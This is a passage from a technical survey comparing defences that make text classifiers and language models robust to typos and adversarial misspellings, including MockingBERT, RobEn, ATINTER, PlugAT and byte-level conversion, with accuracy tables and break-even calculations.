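Few developers can afford to train a large model from scratch, so converting a finished one is attractive. For a classifier, only the input side depends on the vocabulary, because the output is a short list of labels. A generative model depends on it at both ends. Its output layer has a vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary $V$, and compares each with the last internal vector $h$:

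$$P(v\mid h)=\frac{e^{u_v^{\top}h}}{\sum_{v'\in V}e^{u_{v'}^{\top}h}}$$

A language model generates text by choosing a token, adding it to its input, and repeating these steps. If a developer replaces only the front end, the model still outputs the old tokens, which the new front end must then process.

The formula requires a finite list of candidates, but RETVec accepts any string, and its vectors of 256 numbers can't be directly converted into a choice among tokens. Bursztein and colleagues therefore had BERT predict only the 100,000 most frequent words during pre-training. That is acceptable for a classifier, which doesn't need to generate text. For text generation, they tried producing words letter by letter and compressing the vectors into a finite set of codes, but the results were inconclusive.

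Bolmo, the byte-level conversion of Olmo 3 7B by Minixhofer and colleagues, replaces the old output layer with a decoder of four small recurrent layers that generates one byte at a time. The decoder must also mark where each patch ends. When Bolmo processes a prompt, its boundary predictor can use the next byte, but during generation that byte doesn't exist yet. The output layer therefore has two options for each of the 256 byte values, one that continues the patch and one that ends it, for 512 in total.

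Minixhofer and colleagues train the decoder using the fact that the probability of a patch is the product of the probabilities of its bytes. Suppose the original model assigns the token "cat" a probability of 0.18. The decoder matches that probability if, for example, it assigns 0.5 to "c", then 0.6 to "a", then 0.6 to "t" with an end mark, since 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. The end mark distinguishes "cat" from the beginning of "catalogue".

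### How much of the old model survives

Pagnoni and colleagues converted Llama 3.1 by copying its transformer layers into their byte-level design and training the whole model on 220 billion tokens. They trained the copied layers at a tenth of the learning rate used for the new encoder and decoder, so that the copied weights would change more slowly. The converted model scored 63.7 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66.3 for the original and 25.2 for a byte model trained from scratch on the same amount of text. Scores on other tests fell further, such as from 83.4 to 66.6 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

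Bolmo's conversion required less training and preserved more of the original model's performance. The first stage kept the main network frozen and used 9.8 billion tokens. The second trained all the weights on 39.3 billion tokens, which Minixhofer and colleagues put at less than 1 percent of a typical pre-training budget. The table compares average scores.

| Tests | Olmo 3 7B | Bolmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
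| Code | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 48.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Multiple choice, other | 77.7 | 75.8 |
| Questions with free answers | 72.4 | 70.9 |
| Knowledge of characters | 56.0 | 75.1 |

Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the losses to the additional training itself rather than to the switch to bytes. Bolmo is also somewhat slower, generating about 125 bytes per second compared with 150 for the original at the same average patch length. Its encoder still uses the old subword vocabulary, adding at each byte the old embedding of the longest token that ends there. These embeddings aren't strictly necessary, but they allowed the team to use a smaller encoder.

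Training could change every weight in Bolmo's main network, but the network stayed close enough to the original Olmo 3 that later updates to Olmo 3 could be applied to it. Minixhofer and colleagues took a version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions, subtracted the original model's weights, and added the difference to Bolmo's main network. Bolmo's score on IFEval rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, about the same as the instruction-trained Olmo's 66.9 percent.

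The large gain on tests of character knowledge does not show that a model is robust to typos. Those tests ask a model to spell a word or swap two of its letters, and Bolmo's training data included 75 million tokens of similar exercises. Bolmo's published evaluation has no test on misspelled text, and Pagnoni and colleagues report noisy HellaSwag results for the model they trained from scratch, not for the converted Llama. It is still unknown whether a converted model becomes as robust as one that read bytes from the start.

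## How much accuracy is lost, and how much robustness is gained?

Most of these defences are hard to compare, because the studies used different classifiers, texts and attacks. Only Jezabek and Singh seem to have put an imitation module (MockingBERT) and a clustering method (RobEn) in front of the same classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. They tested both methods on film reviews from IMDb, sentences from SST and customer reviews from Yelp.

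### Two defences on the same reviews

SST and Yelp each come in a version with two labels (SST-2 and Yelp-2) and a version with five grades (SST-5 and Yelp-5), where guessing gives about 20 percent accuracy.

The attack is Jezabek and Singh's own black-box method, which misspells the most important words first. Here it can make one edit in each of up to ten words per text. It makes up to four random tries at each word, so it queries the classifier at most 40 times per text. The edits add, delete or swap only inner letters. A second version can also split words and join neighbouring ones.

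Each cell below gives the percent accuracy on clean text, under typos, and under typos with space changes. RobEn uses its agglomerative clusters here, and MockingBERT imitates the generic embeddings.

| Classifier and dataset | Original front end | RobEn | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDb | 88.0 / 60.6 / 58.6 | 78.6 / 72.0 / 53.8 | 86.8 / 70.6 / 69.0 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.4 / 42.2 / 38.8 | 75.8 / 72.6 / 33.8 | 86.2 / 57.0 / 56.8 |
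| BERT, SST-5 | 56.2 / 5.8 / 5.0 | 41.0 / 34.6 / 6.0 | 51.6 / 10.8 / 13.2 |
| BERT, Yelp-2 | 95.2 / 71.2 / 70.4 | 90.4 / 86.4 / 71.0 | 95.2 / 88.6 / 89.8 |
| BERT, Yelp-5 | 61.8 / 27.2 / 25.0 | 52.4 / 42.6 / 26.0 | 60.0 / 40.8 / 41.0 |
| RoBERTa, IMDb | 90.8 / 68.4 / 69.6 | 75.8 / 71.6 / 60.8 | 87.2 / 75.4 / 77.0 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.2 / 48.6 / 46.8 | 78.2 / 74.8 / 40.6 | 88.8 / 62.0 / 62.2 |
| RoBERTa, SST-5 | 57.2 / 8.2 / 7.8 | 39.8 / 34.8 / 7.6 | 52.4 / 16.2 / 15.0 |
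| RoBERTa, Yelp-2 | 96.4 / 76.0 / 78.0 | 91.4 / 87.2 / 75.2 | 96.0 / 88.0 / 88.2 |
| RoBERTa, Yelp-5 | 63.8 / 36.8 / 36.0 | 56.8 / 48.8 / 36.6 | 62.8 / 47.0 / 47.4 |

Averaged over the ten rows, MockingBERT loses 2.7 points on clean text and gains 11.1 points under typos, while RobEn loses 11.4 and gains 18.0. When the attack can also change spaces, MockingBERT gains 12.4 points on average, but RobEn does 2.5 points worse than no defence. RobEn encodes each word separately and cannot rejoin a word that has been split.

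The averages combine very different results across datasets. On Yelp-2, MockingBERT raises BERT's accuracy under typos by 17.4 points without lowering it on clean text. On SST-5, it raises accuracy under typos from 5.8 to 10.8 percent, which is still well below random guessing and of little practical use. Text length probably explains part of this difference. Ten edits affect a small share of a long review, but in a single SST sentence they can damage most of the words that express an opinion.

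### How common must attacks be?

A developer has to weigh the loss on ordinary text against the gain on attacked text. If a share $p$ of incoming texts has been through the attack, a classifier with clean accuracy $C$ and attack accuracy $K$ has an expected accuracy of

$$A(p)=(1-p)\,C+p\,K$$

Suppose a defence costs $c$ points on clean text and gains $g$ points on attacked text. It breaks even where $(1-p)\,c=p\,g$, which gives

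$$p^*=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

For BERT on SST-2, MockingBERT lowers accuracy on clean text by $91.4-86.2=5.2$ points and raises it under typos by $57.0-42.2=14.8$. Its overall accuracy is therefore higher than the original front end's when more than 26 percent of texts are attacked. RobEn is 10.4 points less accurate than MockingBERT on clean text and 15.6 points more accurate under typos, so it is the most accurate of the three when more than 40 percent are attacked. When the attack can also change spaces, MockingBERT's gain rises to 18.0 points, and the threshold for it to outperform the original front end falls to 22 percent. RobEn is never the most accurate in that case, because MockingBERT is more accurate on both clean and attacked text.

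The same calculation gives very different results for the other datasets. The first three columns of figures show the range of attacked shares in which each front end is the most accurate under typos, with BERT as the classifier. The last column shows the attacked share at which MockingBERT becomes more accurate than the original front end if the attack can also change spaces.

| Dataset | Original best | MockingBERT best | RobEn best | MockingBERT leads with space changes |
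|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | below 11% | 11–85% | above 85% | from 10% |
| SST-2 | below 26% | 26–40% | above 40% | from 22% |
| SST-5 | below 35% | never | above 35% | from 36% |
| Yelp-2 | never | at any share | never | at any share |
| Yelp-5 | below 12% | 12–81% | above 81% | from 10% |

With RoBERTa, the thresholds on SST-2 are similar (25 and 45 percent), but MockingBERT's threshold on IMDb is 34 percent instead of 11, because it loses more accuracy on clean text and gains less robustness. When attacks can change spaces, RobEn doesn't lead on any dataset with either classifier.

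These thresholds assume that attackers choose texts at random and use exactly this attack, whatever the defence. In a spam filter only the spammers have a reason to misspell, so the attacked share would be high among spam and close to zero among legitimate mail. The calculation also treats all errors as equally costly. If an error on an attacked text does $k$ times as much harm as an error on a clean one, the threshold becomes

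$$p^*=\frac{c}{c+kg}$$

With $k=5$, MockingBERT's threshold on SST-2 under typos falls from 26 to about 7 percent. Operators concerned mainly with deliberate evasion could therefore justify the module at a much lower rate of attack than those who only want the highest overall accuracy.

### How far to trust the figures

Each score comes from 500 texts, so the SST-2 results with BERT have standard errors of 1.3 to 2.2 points. If the scores are independent, the standard error is about eight points for the 26 percent threshold and seven for the 40 percent threshold. The thresholds show only roughly when each defence becomes worthwhile, and a second sample could easily move either by ten points.

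According to the text of the paper, MockingBERT's effect on clean-text accuracy ranges from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 4.6. But in the table, BERT loses 5.2 points on SST-2 with generic targets (from 91.4 to 86.2) and 7.2 points on SST-5 with fine-tuned targets (from 56.2 to 49.0). The stated range matches the table if we take the better of MockingBERT's two versions for each dataset. A developer who chooses one version in advance should expect the larger losses.

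RobEn's scores are a more serious problem. Jezabek and Singh measured 75.8 percent clean accuracy for RobEn with BERT on SST-2, while Jones and colleagues measured 83.1. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later trained BERT on the same kind of clusters and got 83.9. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of seven points or more, and Jezabek and Singh's plain BERT scored only 2.4 points lower than that of Jones and colleagues.

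A possible cause is that RobEn needs a classifier fine-tuned on its encodings, and Jezabek and Singh may not have used one. They don't say whether they did, and they describe RobEn as a preprocessing step that works with any model. Their results for connected components, RobEn's coarser clusters, are consistent with this explanation. Those clusters change more of the text, so they should do more harm to a classifier not trained on encoded text, and the shortfall is larger with them (69.4 percent, against 80.6 in the original paper).

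If RobEn was tested with the wrong kind of classifier, the ranking could change. The typos in this attack appear to fall within RobEn's permitted edits, so on its own test set RobEn should score at least its exact robust accuracy of 80.7 percent against them. With 83.1 percent on clean text and 80.7 under attack, RobEn would overtake plain BERT at 18 percent, and MockingBERT would never lead on SST-2 under typos. Taking 2.4 points off both RobEn scores, to allow for the weaker BERT, moves the threshold to 23 percent but still leaves no range in which MockingBERT is best. This calculation mixes results from two test sets, so it isn't conclusive, but it shows that MockingBERT's lead between 26 and 40 percent depends on how the comparison handled RobEn. MockingBERT's advantage under space changes is probably more reliable.

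The attack is also weak. With several front ends, accuracy is higher when the attack can make more kinds of edit. For example, the accuracy of RoBERTa with MockingBERT on IMDb rises from 75.4 to 77.0 percent when the attack can also change spaces. An attacker who searched well would do at least as well with more options, so four random tries per word must often miss the damaging edit.

Jezabek and Singh ran the exhaustive attack of Pruthi and colleagues, which tries every permitted single edit, against undefended BERT on IMDb. It lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 66.8 percent. The less thorough attack lowered it to 60.6 percent with up to ten edits, so a single edit found by exhaustive search does nearly as much damage. The exhaustive search needed 1,574 queries per text on average, which they found to be too much computation to repeat against the defended models. They also didn't report results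 for MockingBERT or RobEn with the larger budget of forty words.

### When attackers ignore the limits

A good robustness score can depend heavily on the rules of the test. RobEn fails almost completely against Charmer once the attack may change first letters or use characters other than lowercase letters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran Charmer against BERT with no defence. Under all five restrictions, the attack succeeded on 96.7 percent of correctly classified SST-2 reviews, compared with 1.0 percent when RobEn was used.

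Without the restrictions, the typo corrector seems to have made the attack easier. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 character changes to fool BERT with the corrector, compared with 1.47 without it. This may be because a corrector can change an unusual but harmless string into a wrong word if it wasn't trained on similar strings.

Charmer achieved this result using only characters that already occurred in the test data, which suggests that digits, punctuation and spaces are enough to get past both defences. Removing lookalike characters from other alphabets beforehand would therefore close only part of the gap.

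MockingBERT has no comparable test, since its attacker made only the kinds of edit that its training covered. It may cope better than RobEn because it reads the whole text and doesn't replace unknown strings with a blank. But it performed poorly on spaces when training left them out, which suggests that it would also lose accuracy on unfamiliar edits.

Adversarial training of the whole network is the obvious comparison. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 against Charmer, limited to one character change, and separately against TextGrad, which replaces words. They then attacked the trained models by changing a single character and by substituting synonyms with TextFooler. The figures are percentages, and the last two columns give the share of correctly classified reviews on which the attack succeeded.

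| Training | Clean accuracy | One-character attack | Synonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 92.4 | 64.0 | 95.2 |
| against character changes | 87.2 | 20.3 | 95.2 |
| against word replacements | 80.9 | 67.3 | 71.4 |

Training against character changes lowers accuracy on clean text by 5.2 points, the same loss as MockingBERT's on SST-2. It raises accuracy under the one-character attack from about 33 to 69 percent, for a break-even share of 13 percent. The comparison with MockingBERT is unfair because MockingBERT's attacker could edit ten words but chose them poorly, and the adversarially trained model faced the same attack it was trained on. Still, the result is much better than Jones and colleagues got from random misspellings, and it involves no restriction on first letters or symbols. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training the more promising route to robustness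 against character changes.

The last column shows that training on character changes gives no protection against synonyms, and training on word replacements leaves the model slightly more vulnerable to character changes. Front ends also defend against either character changes or word replacements, but not both. A developer who faces both kinds of attack would therefore have to combine defences, and the losses in accuracy on clean text may add up.

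### Attacks designed around the defence

RobEn's exact robust accuracy already covers adaptive attackers who keep to the permitted edits. Charmer is adaptive to some extent because it queries the defended model and keeps the edits that work. The attack on MockingBERT also queries the defended model, but it follows a fixed list to decide the order in which it attacks words, so it targets the same words whatever the front end.

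The clearest recent example of a full adaptive test uses images rather than text. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that turn a medical scan into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer does with words. It tests six defences, including adding noise to the image, adding noise at the coding step and then taking a majority vote, and retraining the encoder or decoder. None repaired every failure, and several failed once the attacker optimised against the defence directly instead of reusing attacks made for the undefended system.

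This is indirect evidence about text, because an attacker can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount and follow a gradient, and letters can't be changed gradually in this way. The lesson about testing still applies, because most front-end defences for text, including RESTA, which also uses noise and a vote, have been tested only against attacks that weren't designed to beat them.

Loughzali and colleagues also found that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of harm. They measured a simple classifier's performance by AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With MedITok, a tokenizer built for medical images, the classifier scored 0.919 on clean scans. One attack changed 99 percent of the tokens and lowered the score to 0.868. Another changed the same share but moved the internal vectors about twice as far, and the score fell to 0.239.

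Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B arithmetic problems with different kinds of error. Accuracy was 95 percent on clean text, 91 to 93 percent with errors typical of text-scanning software, and 79 percent with swapped letters, even though the scanning errors broke up more words. The researchers suggest that scanning errors produce fragments the model has often seen, while swaps produce unfamiliar ones. A front end that only reduces the number of fragments could therefore miss the errors that reduce accuracy most. The test used only 100 examples per condition, so small differences mean little.

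### Do current models still need protection from typos?

Recent tests suggest that large language models lose accuracy on misspelled text, even though they have seen many misspellings in training, so a robust front end may still help them. But their losses from random typos are much smaller than those that BERT, a small model, suffers under attack.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. Word-level changes included typos, extra spaces, split or merged words and deleted function words. For each model, they averaged the accuracy lost to the most harmful of these changes on each test. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3. Among open models, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters lost 7.5 and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion lost 9.4. These losses fall in a narrow range given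 how much the models differ in size.

Typos alone do less harm than the worst change in the group. They lower Opus 4.5's accuracy on MMLU by roughly 2 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step made it more accurate overall but hardly more robust. Its average drop across three of the most harmful word-level changes went from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The losses are larger in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, who put an error in one in ten words. The table gives average percent accuracy on four reasoning tests.

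| Model | Clean | Neighbouring keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, standard | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.4 | 68.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 47.6 | 45.9 |

The GPT models lost less accuracy than most of the small models, except in thinking mode, where neighbouring-key errors lowered it by 14.7 points. The exact gaps between GPT models are uncertain because their results come from a subset of 100 examples, compared with 1,000 per task for the open models. Inserting fillers such as "um" had almost no effect on the open models, so longer prompts alone don't explain the lost accuracy.

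Much of the accuracy loss in arithmetic comes from swaps that alter numbers. When a swap altered a numeral, models got wrong 77 percent of the problems they had solved in clean form, compared with 33 percent when the swap fell elsewhere. A number often appears only once, so it can't be inferred from the rest of the problem. No front end can repair this kind of error, and a problem with a different number is arguably no longer the same problem.

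This is probably part of the reason another study found smaller losses. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated realistic typing errors on keyboards for 12 languages and left all numbers unchanged. At a typo rate of 10 percent, the largest of three instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models lost 3.7 percent of its score and the smallest lost 9.9 percent. Size helped less consistently in the Qwen 3 family, where the small and large models both lost 5.7 percent and the middle one lost 8.2 percent.

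Averages over languages also hide the weakest cases. With typos, Gemma's average score rose slightly in English but fell by 11.9 percent in Russian, and Qwen's fell by 17.5 percent in Bengali. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* reports that in two larger models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, errors in single Korean letters still do more harm than missing spaces. Apart from RETVec, most front-end defences have been built and tested mainly for English.

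Zhao and colleagues found that natural language inference, a classification task, was more robust than mathematical reasoning. But classification is not always robust. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 open models on short commands from MASSIVE. Among the 28 with reasonable accuracy on clean text, random typos lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 26 points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate on clean text, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most robust model. Each result comes from 500 commands and one random set of typos, so the 1.3 points could be partly luck, but the spread is too wide to be noise. *LANTERN* (2026) also finds that robustness depends on both the model and the dataset, and that some small models score slightly higher on altered questions.

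All of these typos are random or imitate honest mistakes. An attacker who searches for damaging changes does far more harm, at least to older chat models. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that a fast version of the Charmer attack changed the answers of Llama 2-Chat 7B on 95.5 percent of the SST-2 reviews it had classified correctly, with an average of 2.55 character changes. The tests of newer models above include no such search, so their scores are only loose upper bounds on robustness to deliberate misspelling.

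### What a perfect front end could recover

Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems with swapped letters and restored the exact tokens of the clean words, and four open models returned to their clean accuracy. This result was guaranteed, because restoring the tokens rebuilds the original prompt, but it means that a sufficiently good front end could remove the whole loss without changing the later layers.

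Partial repairs recover much less accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B scored 42 percent on 100 arithmetic problems with neighbouring-key typos and 80 percent on the clean versions. Replacing the vectors of the broken tokens with those of nearby clean ones raised the score only to 52 percent.

A typo gives the model the wrong vectors and also changes its attention pattern, which determines how much each position draws on the others. Another experiment separated these two effects. Restoring only the clean attention pattern made three of the four models significantly worse, and restoring only the vectors significantly helped one model. Restoring both recovered 45 to 71 percent of the lost accuracy in three models. The model computes its attention from the vectors, so a complete repair at the input would also correct the attention pattern. These results favour front ends like MockingBERT, which try to return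 both the right vectors and the right number of them, over methods that patch individual fragments.

The break-even formula shows how little accuracy such a repair could lose and still be worthwhile. Suppose a front end undid every typo but lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on all text, as MockingBERT does on clean SST-2 sentences. GPT-5.4 in standard mode loses 9.3 points when one word in ten has a neighbouring-key error. The front end would then raise overall accuracy only if more than 56 percent of prompts were that badly misspelled. If it lowered accuracy by one point instead, the threshold would be 11 percent. If an attacker who searched for damaging edits removed 80 points instead of 9.3, the front end that loses 5.2 points would raise overall accuracy once more than 6.5 percent of prompts were attacked.

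## How easily can one defence be replaced by another?

Attackers change their methods, so a developer also needs to know how much work it takes to replace a defence. Jezabek and Singh argue that because the MockingBERT module is cleanly separated from the rest of BERT, it is "easy to swap out the tokenizer and embedder" when someone devises a new attack. They suspect this would be harder with models that read characters throughout. They make the claim in their discussion of future work and did not test it.

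### The case for swapping MockingBERT

The main reason to expect MockingBERT's module to be easy to replace is that the classifier never changes. The module learns to output BERT's vectors, so any two modules trained on the same vectors are interchangeable, whatever misspellings each has learned to handle. Training a new one also requires no labelled examples.

One module can also serve several classifiers. The version that imitates BERT's generic embeddings worked with all five classifiers tested, so a company wouldn't need a separate replacement for each. However, all five judge the sentiment of reviews, so the result is weak evidence about tasks like MNLI.

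Training a module takes little computing time. Each one learns from 64,000 sentences, repeated five times. Jezabek and Singh report slightly over 20 hours for all their modules, on Nvidia K80 and GTX 1070 Ti cards, which are slow by current standards. Their results seem to involve 16 modules (a generic one and five fine-tuned ones for each of BERT and RoBERTa, plus four for the tests of training data), or about an hour and a quarter each. Evaluating the models under attack took another 25 hours, so a developer who tests each replacement properly may spend more computing time on testing than on training.

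Nobody tested a replacement directly by training a module, encountering a new attack, then training a second module against it and replacing the first. The closest evidence is the comparison of training data on IMDb. If a developer had deployed the module trained only on misspellings and attackers then began to split and join words, switching to the module trained on both would be worthwhile, but some of the earlier protection might be lost. This is also an easy case, because the researchers knew both attacks in advance and could generate unlimited examples of each.

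A real attack may be harder to imitate. The developer has to notice it, work out its rules and write a program that applies them to clean text. For Cyrillic lookalikes, that program is a short list of substitutions. Synonym attacks are harder because the training method needs a single correct original for each altered text. If "film" appears in a review, there is no way to tell whether the writer chose it or an attacker substituted it for "movie". A module that always turned "film" into "movie" would no longer be imitating BERT. Retraining can therefore extend MockingBERT to new ways of damaging words, but not easily to attacks that leave every word intact.

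### Why vectors fit one model and text fits many

BERT and RoBERTa both use vectors of 768 numbers, yet each needed its own MockingBERT module. Matching the length isn't enough, because the order and meaning of the numbers are arbitrary. Suppose we shuffle the 768 positions in BERT's embedding table and rearrange the weights of all later layers to match. If $P$ is the shuffle, $g$ the original later layers and $g'$ the rearranged ones, then for any input vectors $e$

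$$g'(Pe)=g(e)$$

The two models give identical answers to every text, but a module trained for the first would give the second meaningless input. Two separately trained models differ by far more than a shuffle. If they also split words differently, the module would produce the wrong number of vectors too.

Classifiers fine-tuned from the same BERT are an exception, because their embedding tables stay nearly the same.

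A front end that outputs text avoids the problem because each model applies its own tokenizer and embedding table to that text. The developer doesn't need the model's weights, so the defence can work with a commercial service that accepts only text. The drawback is that the front end has to choose one spelling.

A defence that outputs text isn't always portable, though. RobEn also produces words, but only a classifier trained on its output can use them.

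### Rewriting the text

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) puts a more flexible rewriter, ATINTER, in front of a frozen classifier. ATINTER uses T5, a language model that takes in one text and writes another. The base version has 220 million parameters, about twice as many as the BERT classifier it protects.

The training data comes from TextFooler, the synonym attack, which replaces words one at a time until the classifier makes a mistake. If $x$ is the original text and $\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_k$ are the versions after each replacement, the rewriter $T$ learns

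$$T(\hat x_i)=x\quad\text{for every }i,\qquad T(x)=x$$

Training on the intermediate versions teaches the model to undo partial attacks, and the second rule teaches it to leave clean text unchanged. Unlike MockingBERT's training, this method uses the original text as the correct answer even when the attack substitutes synonyms. This can work because an attack tends to pick unusual substitutes, which a language model can learn to recognise.

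On SST-2, the ATINTER rewriter raised the share of texts on which TextFooler failed against BERT from 4.8 to 24.0 percent, while lowering clean accuracy only from 92.4 to 92.0 percent. Unlike vector-based front ends, it also works with other models without further training. It raised the same share from 5.0 to 25.1 percent for RoBERTa and by about 15 points for two smaller models.

It worked less well when moved to other tasks. The table shows, for each dataset, the percentage of texts on which TextFooler failed against a BERT classifier. MR is another collection of film reviews.

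| Dataset | No rewriter | Rewriter trained on SST-2 | Rewriter trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| MR | 10.7 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| AG News | 18.2 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| MNLI | 1.1 | 2.8 | 16.1 |

The improvement of more than 10 percent on AG News claimed in the abstract is the rise from 18.2 to 30.8. That is a real gain for a rewriter trained on film reviews, but less than a quarter of the gain from one trained on news. The borrowed rewriter has almost no effect on MNLI. It does better than the dedicated rewriter on MR, probably because SST-2 has about six times as many training sentences as MR.

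ATINTER gives some protection against attacks it never saw in training. On SST-2, it raised the failure rate of DeepWordBug, which misspells words, from 18.6 to 25.3 percent. It barely changed the failure rate of BAE, which uses BERT to choose replacement words (33.9 to 34.2 percent). A developer facing BAE would therefore probably want a new rewriter, which would need its own training data. TextFooler needs about 95 queries to attack an SST-2 sentence, so an attack that needs a similar number would take roughly six million queries to cover the 68,000 sentences before training could start.

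The rewriter is also slow, taking 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for SHIELD, a defence that retrains the classifier's last layer. Larger rewriters protect better. Five attacks fail an average of 29.4 percent of the time against the base version and 45.9 percent against a version with 3 billion parameters, compared with about 20 percent without a rewriter. But few developers would want to run a model that size in front of a classifier with 110 million parameters. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers could target the rewriter, which they did not test.

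### Adding vectors to a frozen model

Adding new weights beside the original ones also leaves the originals unchanged, and takes fewer resources. *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) places five trainable vectors in front of the text's own vectors, as if the text began with five extra tokens, and adds 35 more at every attention layer. It freezes the 109 million parameters of the trained BERT classifier and trains only 9.9 million new ones, 9.1 percent as many. Removing the additions restores the original classifier exactly.

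The training nudges the word vectors in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, then adjusts the added vectors to correct the answer. A check protects clean accuracy. Let $X$ be a clean text, $X'$ its nudged version and $\nabla L$ the gradient of the error. The quantity

$$F(X',X)\approx-\nabla L(X)^{\top}\,\nabla L(X')$$

is positive when learning from $X'$ would make the answer on $X$ worse. In that case, the program goes back to the previous, milder nudge. To save time, it calculates the gradients for the last layer only.

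These are the results on SST-2, in percent.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary BERT | 92.5 | 4.9 |
| adversarial training of all weights | 92.9 | 16.5 |
| PlugAT | 92.6 | 20.8 |
| PlugAT without the five input vectors | 92.1 | 16.7 |
| PlugAT without the attention vectors | 91.9 | 6.3 |

Under this attack, PlugAT does slightly better than adversarial training of the whole network and trains 4.1 times as fast. On IMDb, it trains 6.1 times as fast and raises accuracy under TextFooler from 12.2 to 36.1 percent.

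The abstract describes the new parameters as additions "to the model inputs", but the last row shows that the additions at the input do little by themselves. Five vectors contain only 3,840 numbers, so this doesn't prove that a larger input module would fail. Still, it means PlugAT's success is evidence for freezing the weights, not for confining a defence to the front end. A developer needs access to every attention layer to use PlugAT.

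PlugAT also transfers unevenly. A module trained on SST-2 gave an IMDb classifier 34.0 percent accuracy under attack, close to the 36.1 percent from the classifier's own module. A module trained on IMDb gave an SST-2 classifier 10.3 percent, about half the 20.8 percent from its own module. Zheng and colleagues compare these results with those of whole models trained on the other dataset. This makes the transfer look better than it is, because those models weren't fine-tuned for the task being tested.

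### What a new attack would require

The next table lists what a developer would have to retrain if a new attack got past each defence. The last column gives whatever drawback each study measured, so its entries are not directly comparable. "Points" means percentage points of clean accuracy lost.

| Defence | Trained again | What one copy can serve | Access to the model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
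| Adversarial Text Normalizer | nothing (new rules) | any model that reads text | text input | no training |
| Typo corrector | the word recogniser | any model that reads text | text input | 0.5–2.0 points (SST) |
| ATINTER | the rewriter | many classifiers, mainly on similar tasks | text input | 95 ms per text |
| Unigram translation | nothing | classifiers with WordPiece or BPE | token IDs | clean accuracy not reported |
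| RESTA | nothing (new noise settings) | settings depend on the model | input vectors | Vicuna's IFEval score falls from 47.0 to 31.4 at $\sigma=0.8$ |
| MockingBERT | the module | classifiers from the same base model | input vectors | just over 20 GPU hours for all versions |
| LOVE | at least the module | models that share the same target vectors | input vectors | 16 million parameters for BERT |
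| PlugAT | the added vectors | one base model, with partial transfer between review datasets | every attention layer | 9.9 million parameters |
| RobEn | the clusters, then each classifier | clusters serve many tasks | classifier training | 10.1 points (six-task average) |
| SEM | the clusters, then the classifier | classifiers trained on its codes | classifier training | 2.8 points (BERT, IMDb) |
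| ASCC-defense | word vectors and classifier | vectors work in new models for the same task | classifier training | 14.7 points (BERT, IMDb) |
| FTML | word vectors and classifier | vectors work in new models for the same task | classifier training | 1.1 points (BERT, IMDb) |
| Random splitting | added or original weights | one model | model training | no loss on Language Game after fine-tuning with one split per token |
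| RETVec | the small network, then the later layers | small network serves many tasks | training from scratch | 0.5 points on GLUE |
| Byte-level conversion (Bolmo) | most or all weights | one language model | full training | 49.1 billion training tokens |

RobEn's clusters are highly reusable but hard to replace. If attackers start changing first letters, new clusters will give many words new codes, and every classifier that uses the clusters will need fine-tuning again.

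RETVec has a similar problem. It is trained only to give similar spellings similar vectors, so a second training run could arrange the vectors quite differently, and classifiers trained on the old ones would no longer work. A developer could probably avoid this by training the new network to imitate the old one's vectors for clean words, as MockingBERT does with BERT's, but Bursztein and colleagues did not report trying it.

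### Swapped front ends in image systems

Researchers working on images have put robust front ends into unchanged systems and attacked the result. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, studied networks that turn a picture into a sequence of codes. An encoder computes vectors, and each vector is then replaced by the nearest one in a fixed list. They retrained only the encoder. If $E$ is the original encoder, $M$ the new one and $B(x)$ the set of permitted alterations of a picture $x$, their objective is

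$$\min_M\;\sum_x\;\max_{\tilde x\in B(x)}\lVert M(\tilde x)-E(x)\rVert_2^2$$

MockingBERT has the same goal but learns from random alterations, whereas this training searches for the alteration that moves the vectors furthest. This training needs no labels, and each step took 1.17 seconds per picture, compared with 2.56 seconds for adversarial training of the whole model.

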